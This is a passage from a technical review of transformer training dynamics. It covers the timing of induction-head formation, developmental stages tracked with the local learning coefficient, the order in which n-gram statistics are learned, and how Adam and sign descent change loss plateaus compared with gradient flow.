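The delay arises partly because the content score depends on the product of a query weight and a key weight. These two weights stay equal in size and at first grow as slowly as the weights in the two-weight model, which produces the factor ln(1/σ). By contrast, the positional head's score depends directly on its rate, so the gradient for that rate does not start out tiny.

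The other cause is that the induction part makes up little of the loss. At the start it contributes about 1/((1 + α)²L), compared with α²/(1 + α)² for the 4-gram part. Doubling the length L therefore doubles the wait. Raising α from 1 to 3, which gives the 4-gram part more weight, quadruples the wait. Starting from σ = 0.001 instead of 0.01 lengthens the wait by half.

The dependence on L comes partly from the choice of target. With Gaussian inputs and a moderate w*, the induction formula averages over many tokens. An average of many such random numbers is close to zero, so the target shrinks as the sequence gets longer. The output of a head that copies one particular word doesn't shrink this way, so the factor L may not apply to it.

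### The same model with other inputs, and a run on WikiText-2

Wang and colleagues simulated their model with SGD on sequences of 40 tokens and saw the four phases. Replacing the Gaussian numbers with tokens that were either +1 or −1 hardly changed the curves. In a version with query and key vectors of length 100, plain gradient descent and Adam both learned the 4-gram part first. Plain gradient descent then stayed on the plateau for the rest of the run, while Adam left it after passing through several smaller ones.

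A test on natural language used a two-layer transformer with MLPs, two heads per layer, token vectors of length 128 and a context of 200 tokens. Both layers trained together on WikiText-2, a small version of WikiText, using SGD and cross-entropy loss for 1,500 passes through the text. The loss showed a clear plateau. The positional weights changed first, while the query and key matrices grew slowly, in a roughly exponential way. The loss left the plateau as these matrices grew.

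This agrees with the explanation based on products of weights, in a model with far fewer simplifications. But the run used SGD, and Wang and colleagues tried Adam only on the toy task, not on text. They also started the weights at a scale of 0.01, about nine times smaller than the standard rule gives for this width, and small initial weights produce plateaus in many models. They measured the combined size of all query and key matrices, which would also grow if attention learned something other than induction, so the run does not show that an induction head ended the plateau.

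### A circuit described by three numbers

In the theory of Wang and colleagues, the first layer is already complete when the second starts to learn. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, train both layers together. Each sequence contains N new item-label pairs followed by one of the items, and the model has to give that item's label.

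The first model was a transformer with two attention layers, one head per layer, no MLPs and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. After training, each weight matrix had one dominant pattern. In the first layer, every position attended to the one before it. In the second, a token attended to positions where the first layer had stored the same token. The output matrix then passed on the token the second layer had retrieved.

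To explain this structure, Muşat and colleagues simplified the model further. They merged the query and key matrices, removed the value matrices, and appended each layer's output to its input instead of adding the two. They represented items, labels and position markers as random vectors of length D. The model has 28D² weights, or 280,000 for D = 100, but they prove that 19 numbers are enough to describe it at any point in training. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that every gradient is an average over all possible data.

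Rotating all the item vectors in the same way leaves their distribution unchanged, so by symmetry the average gradient must be unchanged too. Only multiples of the identity matrix stay the same under every rotation, so each block of a weight matrix reduces to a single number, or to two for blocks that compare positions. A model trained with SGD ended up with the predicted structure.

Only three of the 19 numbers became large:

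- α makes each label attend to its item in the first layer.
- β makes the final item attend, in the second layer, to the label that has stored a matching item.
- γ passes the retrieved label to the output.

When Muşat and colleagues fixed the other 16 at zero, the induction head formed slightly sooner. They then analysed gradient flow for these three numbers, starting from zero. They assumed that all input vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and that the question always concerns the last pair. If a number counts as learned once it exceeds ½, the times are

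γ: Θ(N), β: Θ(N²), α: Θ(N²),

where Θ(N²) means that the time grows in proportion to N² for large N.

As in the sparse attention model of Zucchet and colleagues, the output weight γ is learned first. Its gradient is proportional to 1/N, the share of the correct label in an untrained average. The gradient of the second layer's weight β is weaker. It depends on labels having stored their items, but the untrained first layer stores only an average, in which the right item also has a share of about 1/N. The two factors multiply, so the gradient of β is proportional to 1/N². Once β and γ have been learned, the first layer has a strong gradient and its weight α follows quickly. Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the wait about four times as long, and simulations with different values of N followed this quadratic curve.

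The assumption about the last pair simplifies the analysis. The last item appears only in averages computed near the end of the sequence, while an earlier item also appears in the averages stored at every later label, so an untrained first layer distinguishes earlier pairs less clearly. Even so, the exponent 2 is close to the 2.25 that Zucchet and colleagues measured for the number of pairs in their associative recall task, using a deeper transformer, discrete tokens and Adam.

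When both layers train together in Muşat and colleagues' model, the first layer learns to attend correctly only after the second, which differs from the order that Wang and colleagues impose. But when Wang and colleagues trained both layers together on WikiText-2, the positional weights changed early. This difference may come from how the models represent position. A single learned rate is enough to favour nearby tokens in the WikiText-2 run, whereas positions in Muşat and colleagues' model are random vectors, and attention has to learn how they are related. Wang and colleagues note that their analysis may be difficult to extend to rotary position encoding, a popular method.

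### A formula for pretraining on text

To find out when induction heads form in pretraining, Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text. They varied the batch size B (the number of sequences per update) and the context size C (the number of tokens per sequence). They also included six Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for a total of 35 models. They fitted three straight lines to the curve of the highest prefix-matching score and took the point where the first two meet as the point where an induction head starts to form.

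The number of updates before this point was approximately

U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62).

For B = 16 and C = 1,024, this gives about 2,800 updates, or about 46 million tokens (U·B·C). For Pythia, with B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, it gives about 390 updates, or about 820 million tokens. This difference helps explain why earlier researchers disagreed about how many tokens a model needs before induction heads form.

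The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates the formula's accuracy. Both numbers contain the factor B·C, which varies greatly between runs, so they would correlate even if the formula predicted the updates poorly. A stricter test is to fit the formula to 80% of the models and predict the updates for the rest. In five such tests, the formula explained 77% to 93% of the variation.

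Model size made no significant difference. This agrees with the theory of Muşat and colleagues, in which the same three numbers form the head however long the vectors are. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger Pythia models tended to learn abilities earlier, which seems to conflict with this result. However, they examined a range of tasks at checkpoints mostly 1,000 steps apart, and the formula predicts that the first induction heads in Pythia start to form well before step 1,000.

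### Why longer contexts help in text

Both toy theories predict a longer wait when the context is longer, but they measure time differently from Aoyama and colleagues.

| Work | Inputs | Training | Measure of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, theory | Gaussian numbers | Gradient flow, small initial weights, one layer at a time | Gradient-flow time until the loss on the induction part falls |
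| Muşat and colleagues, timing | Perpendicular vectors of length 1 | Gradient flow from zero, three trainable numbers | Gradient-flow time until all three exceed ½ |
| Aoyama and colleagues | Tokens of web text | Adam for Pythia, optimiser not named for the GPT-2-style models | Updates until a head's score starts to rise |

Gradient-flow time corresponds to the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate, so the fair comparison is with updates rather than tokens. The effect of a longer context also differs: in the simplified model it adds pairs but still contains only one question, whereas in real training it gives the model more tokens to predict.

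Doubling the context length in text reduces the number of updates before induction heads form by about 35%, whereas Wang and colleagues predict that the time will double and Muşat and colleagues that it will quadruple. The number of tokens does increase by about 30%, but this does not make the predictions correct, because time in the toy theories is not measured in tokens.

The learning-rate schedule accounts for part of this result. In the GPT-2-style models, the learning rate rose gradually over the first 1% of training. All the models were trained on the same billion tokens, so those with shorter contexts needed more updates and had a longer warm-up. With B = 16, the warm-up lasted about 9,800 updates for C = 64 and 610 for C = 1,024, and the heads appeared after roughly 20,300 and 3,200 updates, respectively. If we count only the updates after the warm-up, the heads still took about four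 times as many updates to appear with C = 64 as with C = 1,024, down from about six times.

Aoyama and colleagues suggest that in text, a longer context increases the number of tokens per update, contains more repeated word pairs, and makes the right token harder to find. Only the last of these effects appears in the theory of Muşat and colleagues. We can use the formula to roughly remove the first effect by doubling C and halving B, which keeps the number of tokens per update the same. U still falls by about 16%. When Aoyama and colleagues refitted the exponents to six configurations with three random starts each, they got −0.47 for B and −0.59 for C. With these exponents, U falls by only about 8%. The number of tokens per update therefore seems to explain most of the benefit of a longer context.

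The difficulty of finding the right token may still matter for very long contexts. In other runs with B = 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, heads appeared to form later again at the longest contexts. Aoyama and colleagues think that the benefits of a longer context level off while the search keeps getting harder, but they are unsure whether this causes the reversal or whether the reversal is systematic. A direct test would vary the distance between repeated word pairs while keeping the number of pairs and the batch size fixed.

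### Repetition and burstiness

Natural text is bursty, meaning that a word that has just appeared is more likely than usual to appear again soon. Chan and colleagues (2022) found that burstiness promotes in-context learning in a task where transformers classify images from labelled examples. Muşat and colleagues suggest that this happens because burstiness brings related items closer together, which shortens the effective context. If so, the quadratic law implies that halving the effective context would cut the time induction heads take to form to a quarter.

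Aoyama and colleagues tested the effect of repetition in real text by selecting fixed-length passages to vary the share that contained at least one repeated bigram. They kept the batch size and context size constant. With more repetition, the prefix-matching score rose more steeply and reached a higher level, but it did not start to rise significantly earlier. When only 30% of the passages contained a repeated bigram, no induction head formed.

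This is compatible with the toy models, in which repetition shortens the plateau. Muşat et al. and Zucchet et al. measure the time until a quantity crosses a threshold, and a curve that starts at the same point but rises faster crosses it sooner. The results therefore agree that repetition makes a head reach a given strength sooner, but they do not support the idea that it makes the head start earlier.

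Aoyama and colleagues then separated two properties of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the passage. Reliability is the share of these repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In "the cat sat and the cat saw the dog sleep", three of the ten words are repeats, so the frequency is 0.3. Only one of the three is followed by the same word as before, so the reliability is 1/3.

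They trained 60 models on artificial sequences of 64 tokens. The sequences followed the bigram statistics of web text, but Aoyama and colleagues set the frequency and reliability in the second half of each sequence. The boundary between models with and without induction heads was approximately

reliability = 0.156 · frequency^(−0.378).

This requires a reliability of about 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1, and about 0.16 at a frequency of 0.9. Reliability matters more than frequency because extra opportunities to copy are of little use when copying is usually wrong. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 produces as many repeated bigrams as a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1, but only the first combination led to an induction head.

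The boundary does not transfer directly to natural text. Models trained on natural text with a context size of 64 tokens formed induction heads, even though passages of that length in Aoyama and colleagues' web text have an average frequency of 0.17 and an average reliability of 0.07, far below the boundary. In the artificial data, every token repeats at the same rate, and Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether that is realistic. In real text, a name or technical term may repeat very reliably even if most words do not, so an average over all words can hide the repetitions that matter. The artificial vocabulary also had only 10,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for natural text.

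### Competition with n-grams

Earlier studies cited by Aoyama and colleagues, including one by Olsson and colleagues, found that language models learn bigrams before they form induction heads. The theory of Wang and colleagues has the same order, although their target contains a 4-gram. They chose a 4-gram because a two-layer model already has the current and previous tokens available when it forms an induction head, so simpler rules would be too easy.

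The theory also predicts that a larger n-gram part delays the induction head. Aoyama and colleagues did not measure such a delay, but one of their experiments complicates the idea that n-grams only compete with induction. They compared artificial languages in which each token influences the next with languages that lack this local dependency and so have no underlying bigram patterns. Without the dependency, induction heads did not form, according to the prefix-matching score, even when frequency and reliability were both 0.9. If n-grams only competed with induction, one might expect induction heads to form more easily in these languages.

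With local dependency and the same high repetition, induction heads formed in every case. Near the boundary, with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, they formed only when word frequencies also followed Zipf's law and words belonged to categories with similar continuations. None of these settings played a role in the toy theories, where the n-gram part was an easier way to reduce the loss.

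Other measures, however, found signs of copying in some of the highly repetitive languages without local dependency, and Aoyama and colleagues could not explain the disagreement. The experiment also recorded whether heads formed, but not when. To test the predicted delay, researchers could keep the repetition fixed, gradually strengthen the bigram patterns, and count the updates until a head appears.

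### Earlier heads and the final loss

Models whose induction heads form earlier are not always better. Aoyama and colleagues compared runs with the same context size and total number of tokens but different batch sizes. Raising the batch size from 4 to 64 made the heads form after fewer updates and lowered the final validation loss. At larger batch sizes, the heads formed slightly earlier still, but the loss rose. Varying the context size gave a similar pattern, even though they evaluated every model on 64-token passages so that none could benefit from a longer context.

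Aoyama and colleagues relate this to the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches improve the gradient only slightly. With a fixed amount of text, larger batches mean fewer updates, and at some point the loss of updates outweighs the better gradients. Batch size may therefore affect both when the heads form and the final loss, without one causing the other. To test whether the timing itself affects the loss, researchers would have to change when the heads form while keeping the batch size, context size and text fixed.

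## Stages in the training of small language models

An induction head forms in one abrupt change. Saddle-to-saddle theories predict a series of such changes during training, so the loss should fall in steps. But a language model's loss on ordinary text usually falls smoothly, apart from the bump that accompanies induction heads. Either the theories fail for text, or averaging the loss hides the steps. To look for hidden steps, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the local learning coefficient alongside the loss.

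### The local learning coefficient

The coefficient describes how much freedom the weights have to change without raising the loss. Take a minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of all nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln(1/ε))^(m−1),

where λ is the local learning coefficient and c and m are constants. In simple cases m = 1 and the logarithm drops out.

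For two weights and the loss w₁² + w₂², these settings fill a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁², the second weight is unused, the disc becomes a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ = ½. Each bowl-shaped direction contributes ½ to λ, however steep the bowl is. A flatter direction such as w⁴ contributes ¼, and an unused one contributes nothing. In the two-weight model with loss ½(1 − w₁w₂)², the minima form a curve, so one direction is unused and λ = ½. A loss surface with a low λ is called degenerate, and one can think of λ as a rough measure of the model's complexity.

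Nobody can calculate this volume for millions of weights, so Hoogland and colleagues used an estimator by Lau and colleagues. It starts from a saved checkpoint w* and takes a random walk through nearby weights. Each step follows the gradient on a batch, adds random noise and pulls the weights back towards w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss along the walk − loss at w*),

where nβ controls how strongly the walk favours low losses. In a bowl-shaped direction the loss rises by 1/(2nβ) on average, so that direction contributes ½, as it should. In a degenerate landscape, the walk finds many places with a low loss and the estimate is smaller.

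For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 walks of 200 steps per checkpoint, with nβ = 100/ln 100 ≈ 21.7. With this setting, an average rise of 2 in the loss would give an estimate of 43, far below the value for a model with no degeneracy, which is half the number of parameters, or about 1.7 million. How the estimate changes over training is therefore more informative than its size.

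The definition also assumes that w* is a minimum, and a half-trained model has not reached one. The estimates were stable when the pull towards w* was strong enough, but Hoogland and colleagues say that explaining why is an open theoretical problem.

The idea of using λ to find stages comes from singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian inference for models with degenerate loss surfaces. With n training samples, Bayesian inference favours the region of weights with the lowest value of approximately

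nL + λ ln n,

where L is the loss. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but a coefficient 10 higher. The simpler solution wins until 0.01n exceeds 10 ln n, which happens at about 9,100 samples, and then the preference switches abruptly. But n counts samples, not training steps, and Adam does not perform Bayesian inference. Hoogland and colleagues use the theory only as an analogy.

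The stage boundaries are the points where the smoothed curve of λ̂ has zero or nearly zero slope against the logarithm of training time. The boundaries depend on the amount of smoothing, the spacing of the checkpoints, the time scale and the threshold for "nearly zero".

### Five stages in a model trained on text

The language model had two attention layers with eight heads each, layer normalisation, no MLPs and about 3.4 million parameters. Hoogland and colleagues trained it on a subset of the Pile, a large and varied collection of English text, using AdamW with weight decay and a constant learning rate of 0.001. They trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens, without repeating any text, and used the coefficient to divide the run into five stages. The token counts in the table follow from the batch size of 100 and the context length of 1,024.

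| Stage | Steps | Tokens seen by the end | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | 0.09 billion | Learns bigrams |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | 0.67 billion | Uses position and learns frequent longer n-grams |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | 0.87 billion | Forms previous-token heads |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | 1.74 billion | Forms induction heads |
| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | 5.12 billion | No significant change identified |

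A separate measurement supports each of the first four entries. The model's predictions came closest to the bigram frequencies of the training text near step 900, with a cross-entropy only 0.3 above the minimum. Removing the position information made no difference before that point but raised the loss afterwards. During the second stage, the model became much better at completing common sequences of three and four tokens. Its small vocabulary splits "Linux" into "L", "in" and "ux", for example, so the model has to learn such sequences even to spell familiar words.

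In the third stage, two heads in the first layer increasingly attended to the previous token, and this continued in the fourth. Two heads in the second layer then became induction heads, and the model got better at predicting late tokens in a text relative to early ones. The parts of this circuit had started to connect during the second stage, before this was visible in the attention patterns or outputs.

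These induction heads formed later than Aoyama and colleagues' formula suggests. For this batch size and context length, the formula gives about 1,400 updates before the prefix-matching score starts to rise, but the main rise came after step 8,500. Aoyama and colleagues fitted their formula to models with at least 50 million parameters, so it may not apply to such a small model without MLPs.

### Plateaus in the coefficient, not in the loss

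Plateaus in the coefficient define these stages. Hoogland and colleagues do not clearly see the stage boundaries in the language model's loss, although they mention a bump in the loss after the coefficient falls in the third stage. So the run supports the idea that a transformer learns different things in sequence under AdamW, but it does not show the staircase-shaped loss curve that the toy theories predict.

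The fall in the third stage is another mismatch, because each step in deep linear networks makes the model more complex, and λ also rises in the example from singular learning theory. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may account for the fall, but they don't have a full explanation.

They applied the same method to a transformer trained on in-context linear regression, where the first two boundaries are clearly visible in the loss. This model had two layers with MLPs and about 52,000 parameters, and they trained it with Adam for 500,000 steps. In the first 1,000 steps, it learned to ignore the prompt and predict values close to zero, which is the best guess without the examples. Toy models with tiny initial weights predict almost zero from the start, so the transformer ended its first stage roughly where those models begin. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it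 learned to use the examples.

In the next two stages, the regression model kept improving on typical prompts but got worse on prompts with unusually large inputs. The coefficient fell, and many weights in the model's final normalisation layer shrank to zero even though training included no weight decay. Analyses that leave out normalisation cannot predict this change.

The evidence is a correlation between the coefficient and other measurements, despite the word "drives" in the paper's title. Hoogland and colleagues leave establishing a causal link to future work. One test would be to change the training data. If frequent bigrams cause the first boundary, for instance, making them less frequent should move or remove it. Hoogland and colleagues think their vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens may make this boundary more prominent, because a larger vocabulary spreads the same text over many rarer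 bigrams.

### A closer look at the same model

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied how individual heads in this model affect different kinds of token. They measured how the overall loss and the loss on a particular token varied together under small random changes to one head's weights. The head supports the prediction of that token if changes that harm the model overall also make the token less likely, and suppresses it if they make the token more likely. The model has 16 heads, so this gives 16 numbers for each token in its context. They call these numbers susceptibilities and plot them in two dimensions with UMAP, which keeps similar points close together but can distort larger distances.

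At step 900, tokens of different types were still mixed in the plot. Almost 99% of the variation lay along one direction, which separates tokens that most heads support from tokens that most heads suppress. By step 17,500, the plot had separated into regions for word beginnings, word endings, numbers and repeated sequences. The second most important direction reflects the induction circuit. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, its share of the variation among repeated sequences rose from 2.3% to 6.4%.

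The susceptibilities for repeated sequences began to change slowly around step 2,000, long before the stage in which the induction heads form. The change became rapid shortly before step 10,000. The transition was more gradual than the stage boundaries suggest.

Wang, Baker and colleagues also found a group of spaces and line breaks that separated from the other tokens. Within this group, a token's position in the plot depends on how many such tokens come before it, which suggests that the model learns to count them. The group was visible by step 9,000 and was still moving after step 17,500, so some change continues in the fifth stage. It is unclear which heads do the counting. The small vocabulary, in which separate space tokens are common, probably makes the structure more prominent. The work does not independently confirm the stages, since it examines the same model at checkpoints chosen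 to match them.

### From single tokens to longer n-grams

Larger models also learn n-grams in the same order. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five GPT-2-style models, each with 124 million parameters, on English web text for a million steps. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of the generated passages contained the phrase "of the first".

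Chang and colleagues then compared the models' predictions with n-gram models of the training text. The predictions were most similar to single-token frequencies around step 1,000, then to bigrams, 3-grams, 4-grams and 5-grams in turn. The match was only approximate at every stage.

The GPT-2-style models learned single-token frequencies first, even though they have skip connections. This order agrees with the theory of Chen and colleagues but not with that of Im and colleagues. Small embeddings could explain the difference, and the model of Im and colleagues leaves them out.

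Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, relate this order to a similar pattern in image models, which first learn the means and covariances of pixels and only later more complex statistics. They represent each token as a one-hot vector, so that x_a is 1 if the first token is a and 0 otherwise, and y_b is 1 if the second token is b and 0 otherwise. The mean of x_a is then the frequency of token a, the mean of the product x_a y_b is the frequency of the pair "a b", and the means of longer products are the frequencies of longer sequences.

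Belrose and colleagues also tested Pythia models on artificial text that matched only the single-token or bigram frequencies of the Pile. The loss on this text fell early in training, then rose, and later fell to an even lower level. They attribute the second fall to in-context learning. The rise probably occurs because the models begin to rely on longer patterns, which are missing from the artificial text. Learning a new pattern can therefore change how a model uses an old one, whereas the independent copies of the two-weight model keep whatever they have learned.

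### How much the stages vary between runs

Repeating a training run with a different random seed changes the initial weights and usually the order of the data. Hoogland and colleagues found the first four stages of their language model's training in all five seeds. The last stage was less consistent and split into two in three of the seeds. Wang, Baker and colleagues found a similar overall arrangement of token types in four seeds of the same model, although the heads that did the same job differed between seeds.

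Chang and colleagues found similar regularity for individual tokens. They recorded each model's loss on a million tokens of unseen text, each in a fixed context. A typical token's learning curve in the first run was closer to its own curve in a second run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. The times at which models learned each token had an average correlation of 0.84 between runs. Models learned frequent tokens earlier and with less variation.

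The five models agreed most when their predictions resembled single-token frequencies. Agreement then declined slowly, reached a low near the 5-gram stage, and rose again for the rest of training. A theory based on token frequencies is therefore most likely to predict the order of learning early in a run, when those frequencies largely determine the models' predictions.

*PolyPythias* (2025) extends the comparison to fifty Pythia training runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes. Most runs were stable. Baherwani and colleagues found that Pythia models of the same size can learn a particular ability at very different times. The two findings are compatible because a single ability accounts for little of the loss, so its timing can vary widely while the loss curves remain nearly identical.

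### How sudden gains can add up to a smooth loss

For the same reason, a model could learn everything in sudden steps and still have a smooth loss curve. Suppose skill k contributes 1/k² to the loss, and the model learns it all at once at time k. The loss remaining at time t is then the sum of 1/k² over all k greater than t, which is close to 1/t.

| Time t | Remaining loss | Share of the loss removed by the latest skill |
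|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.645 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.395 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.095 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 1.0% |

The first few steps are easy to see, but later ones are tiny compared with the remaining loss. Real text also has some loss that no model can remove. If that loss is 3, the step at time 10 lowers the total loss by only 0.3%.

A deep linear network behaves almost like this if its patterns have strengths of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, with the kth pattern having strength 1/k. A pattern of strength s contributes ½s² to the loss, which here is 1/(2k²). The network has half learned it at time (1/(2s)) ln(s/u₀), which is nearly proportional to k when the starting value u₀ is very small. Weaker patterns also grow more slowly, and the kth takes 2.2k units of time to go from 10% to 90% learned. With u₀ = 10⁻⁸, the patterns follow one another at intervals of about 8 units, so from the fourth pattern on, each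 rise lasts longer than the interval between patterns. With many patterns of decreasing strength, the steps in the loss blur into a smooth curve even in this toy model.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) proposes that networks learn many separate skills, and that the frequencies at which these skills are useful produce the power laws seen in scaling. It assumes that a network learns the most frequently useful skills first and that this frequency falls off as a power law across skills.

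Chang and colleagues' learning curves support part of this account. Their models' average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on individual tokens often changed suddenly, and at similar times in different runs. Late in training, however, the checkpoints were up to 25,000 steps apart, so a change that looks sudden may have taken thousands of steps.

Some apparent jumps also come from the way researchers measure success. If a model has to get ten tokens right, and its accuracy on each one rises steadily from 50% to 90%, its success rate goes from 0.1% to 35%. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) describes a dispute over whether this explains most sudden abilities. Some researchers argue that continuous measures show smooth progress, while others still find jumps with such measures. The sudden changes that Chang and colleagues found are harder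 to explain this way, because the team measured log probability, which is continuous.

Other observations fit the simple sum less well. The loss on many tokens fell and then rose for a time, and on some tokens this happened repeatedly. Chang and colleagues argue that some abilities depend on others, as an induction head depends on a previous-token head, whereas the sum treats every skill as independent. A smooth power law also doesn't require sudden gains, since Liu and colleagues derived one from attention that gradually becomes more concentrated. A better test would be to group tokens by when their largest drop in loss occurred, and check how much of the total improvement these drops account for.

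### Steps that depend on the amount of data

Steps should be easier to see if a language has only a few levels of structure and each contributes a lot to the loss. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on such artificial languages in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, mainly to study how multilingual models represent translations. Each sentence is generated as a tree. A hidden symbol at the top expands into two symbols, each of these expands into two more, and after four levels there are 16 tokens. Every symbol can expand in several ways, and the model sees only the final tokens.

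Because the rules are known, Doshi and colleagues could calculate the lowest possible loss for a model that has learned the rules only up to a given level. They trained eight-layer transformers with AdamW on different numbers of sentences. As the training set grew, the test loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the calculated values. The steps predicted by theory therefore appear in this setting, which has discrete tokens, several layers and AdamW.

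But the horizontal axis of this staircase is the size of the training set. For each point, Doshi and colleagues trained a separate model until it stopped improving and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. A model on a plateau has too few examples to learn the next level of rules, so training it longer on the same sentences would not help. A plateau in training time can occur even when the model has enough data, because small gradients make it improve slowly.

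The experiment therefore does not show whether the loss falls in steps during a single run. A model with enough data might learn the levels one after another or partly at the same time. Doshi and colleagues cite a study by Garnier-Brun and colleagues (2025) that tracked transformers during training on a similar language and found that they learn correlations over short distances first, then over longer ones.

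The language model of Hoogland and colleagues saw new text at every step, so it is hard to tell whether a plateau ended because of the additional optimiser steps or the additional text. Training the same model for many passes over a fixed, smaller part of the Pile would help to separate the two. If a stage still appeared after enough additional steps, the first run had needed more optimiser steps, and if it never appeared, the model had needed more text.

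## Loss plateaus under Adam and other optimisers

Predictions about plateaus and the order of learning may fail when training uses Adam instead of gradient flow, because Adam's steps don't necessarily shrink with the gradient near a saddle point.

### The two-weight model under sign descent

In the two-weight model with equal starting weights, sign descent at unit speed gives dw/dt = 1 until w reaches 1. Each weight therefore takes 0.49 units of time to grow from 0.01 to 0.5, and 0.4999 units to grow from 0.0001 to 0.5. Under gradient flow, these take 4.06 and 8.66 units. Time units differ between the two rules, so times can be compared only within each rule. Reducing the starting weight from 0.01 to 0.0001 more than doubles the time under gradient flow but adds only 2% under sign descent.

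The loss curve still starts flat under sign descent, because moving w from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the loss by only 2%, however fast w moves. But this flat part takes 10% of the time needed to reach w = 0.9, compared with 43% under gradient flow.

The order of learning can also change. The next table shows two copies of the model with targets of 1 and 0.1, both starting from w = 0.01.

| Rule and measure | Target 1 | Target 0.1 |
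|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow, time until half learned | 4.6 | 34.5 |
| Sign descent, time until half learned | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Sign descent, time until fully learned | 0.99 | 0.31 |

Sign descent finishes learning the weak pattern first because its weights only have to reach √0.1 ≈ 0.32 instead of 1. At that point, the product of the weights is 0.1 in both copies. Learning the strong pattern has lowered the loss by 0.095 and learning the weak one by 0.005, so the reversed order would be hard to see in the total loss.

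### How Adam differs from sign descent

Gradient noise makes Adam's average step smaller. If a weight's gradient has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average step is roughly ημ/√(μ² + σ²), where η is the learning rate. When σ is a hundred times larger than μ, the average step is about a hundredth of what it would be without noise.

The effect of noise on a plateau depends on whether the noise shrinks with the weights near the saddle. In the two-weight model, noise in the target enters the gradient multiplied by a weight, so signal and noise shrink together and Adam moves at a steady, reduced speed. If the noise instead keeps a standard deviation of 0.1 however small the weights are, the average speed near the saddle is about w/0.1, which is again proportional to w. Reaching w = 0.5 then takes about 0.7 units of time from 0.01 and 1.2 from 0.0001, so the length of the plateau again depends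 on the initial weights. This estimate leaves out the random movement caused by noise, which can push the weights off the saddle.

Measurements confirm that sign descent can overstate the difference. In the sparse attention task, sign descent would raise the score of the relevant position at a constant rate, so the plateau would grow only as ln T. Zucchet and colleagues found that the plateau under Adam grew as a power of T, with measured exponents between 0.29 and 0.80.

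Adam's constant ε can also bring the plateau back. Without noise, a positive gradient g produces a step of ηg/(g + ε), with ε usually 10⁻⁸. If the output depends on a product of five weights, each equal to 0.01, the gradient for each is about 0.01⁴ = 10⁻⁸ and the step is half its full size, η. With weights of 0.001, the gradient is about 10⁻¹² and the step shrinks to about 0.01% of η.

Adam also averages over past gradients, for about 1/(1 − β₁) steps in m and 1/(1 − β₂) steps in v. If the gradients stay small for a while, v decays, and Adam multiplies any new gradient by a larger factor. Eventually the steps overshoot and the loss jumps, which raises v again. Tang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, mapped these spikes in six models trained with AdamW, including a transformer that predicts the next character in Shakespeare. The boundary between settings with and without spikes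 was close to

1 − β₂ = C(1 − β₁),

with spikes at larger values of β₂.

The simplest toy model, Adam on the loss x²/2, gives the wrong boundary for spikes, with 1 − β₂ proportional to roughly the cube of 1 − β₁. With β₁ = 0.99 and β₂ = 0.999, the fitted boundaries imply spikes in a transformer trained on modular division but not in the toy model. A steeper loss, |x|ⁿ with n above 2, restores the nearly straight boundary. Tang and colleagues trace the steepness to cross-entropy. Once a model's predictions are confident, its loss is quadratic only within a region about as wide as one step.

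Finally, sign descent depends on how the patterns line up with individual weights. For example, suppose a single 2 × 2 weight matrix starts at zero and trains on the squared distance to a diagonal target matrix with entries 1 and 0.1. Sign descent learns the weak pattern by time 0.1 and the strong one by time 1.

Rotating both patterns by 45 degrees gives a target with 0.55 on the diagonal and 0.45 elsewhere. Sign descent first raises all four entries together, which builds only the strong pattern. At time 0.45 the model has learned 90% of the strong pattern and none of the weak one, which it learns between times 0.45 and 0.55. The rotation therefore reverses the order of learning under sign descent, but it makes no difference under gradient flow. Patterns in a real network do not necessarily line up with single weights, so we cannot use the two-weight result to predict which pattern Adam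 will learn first.

### Between gradient flow and sign descent

Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026), in *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, study a family of rules that includes both gradient flow and sign descent:

dw/dt = −sign(g)|g|^(q−1),

where g is the gradient for the weight w. Setting q = 2 gives gradient flow, and q = 1 gives sign descent. Their models are diagonal networks, in which each coefficient x is a product of L weights that affect nothing else. The patterns therefore line up with the weights by design. They treat the case L = 2 as a simplified stand-in for the product of the query and key matrices.

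If all L weights start at the same small size, x at first grows as

dx/dt ∝ x^m, with m = q(L − 1)/L.

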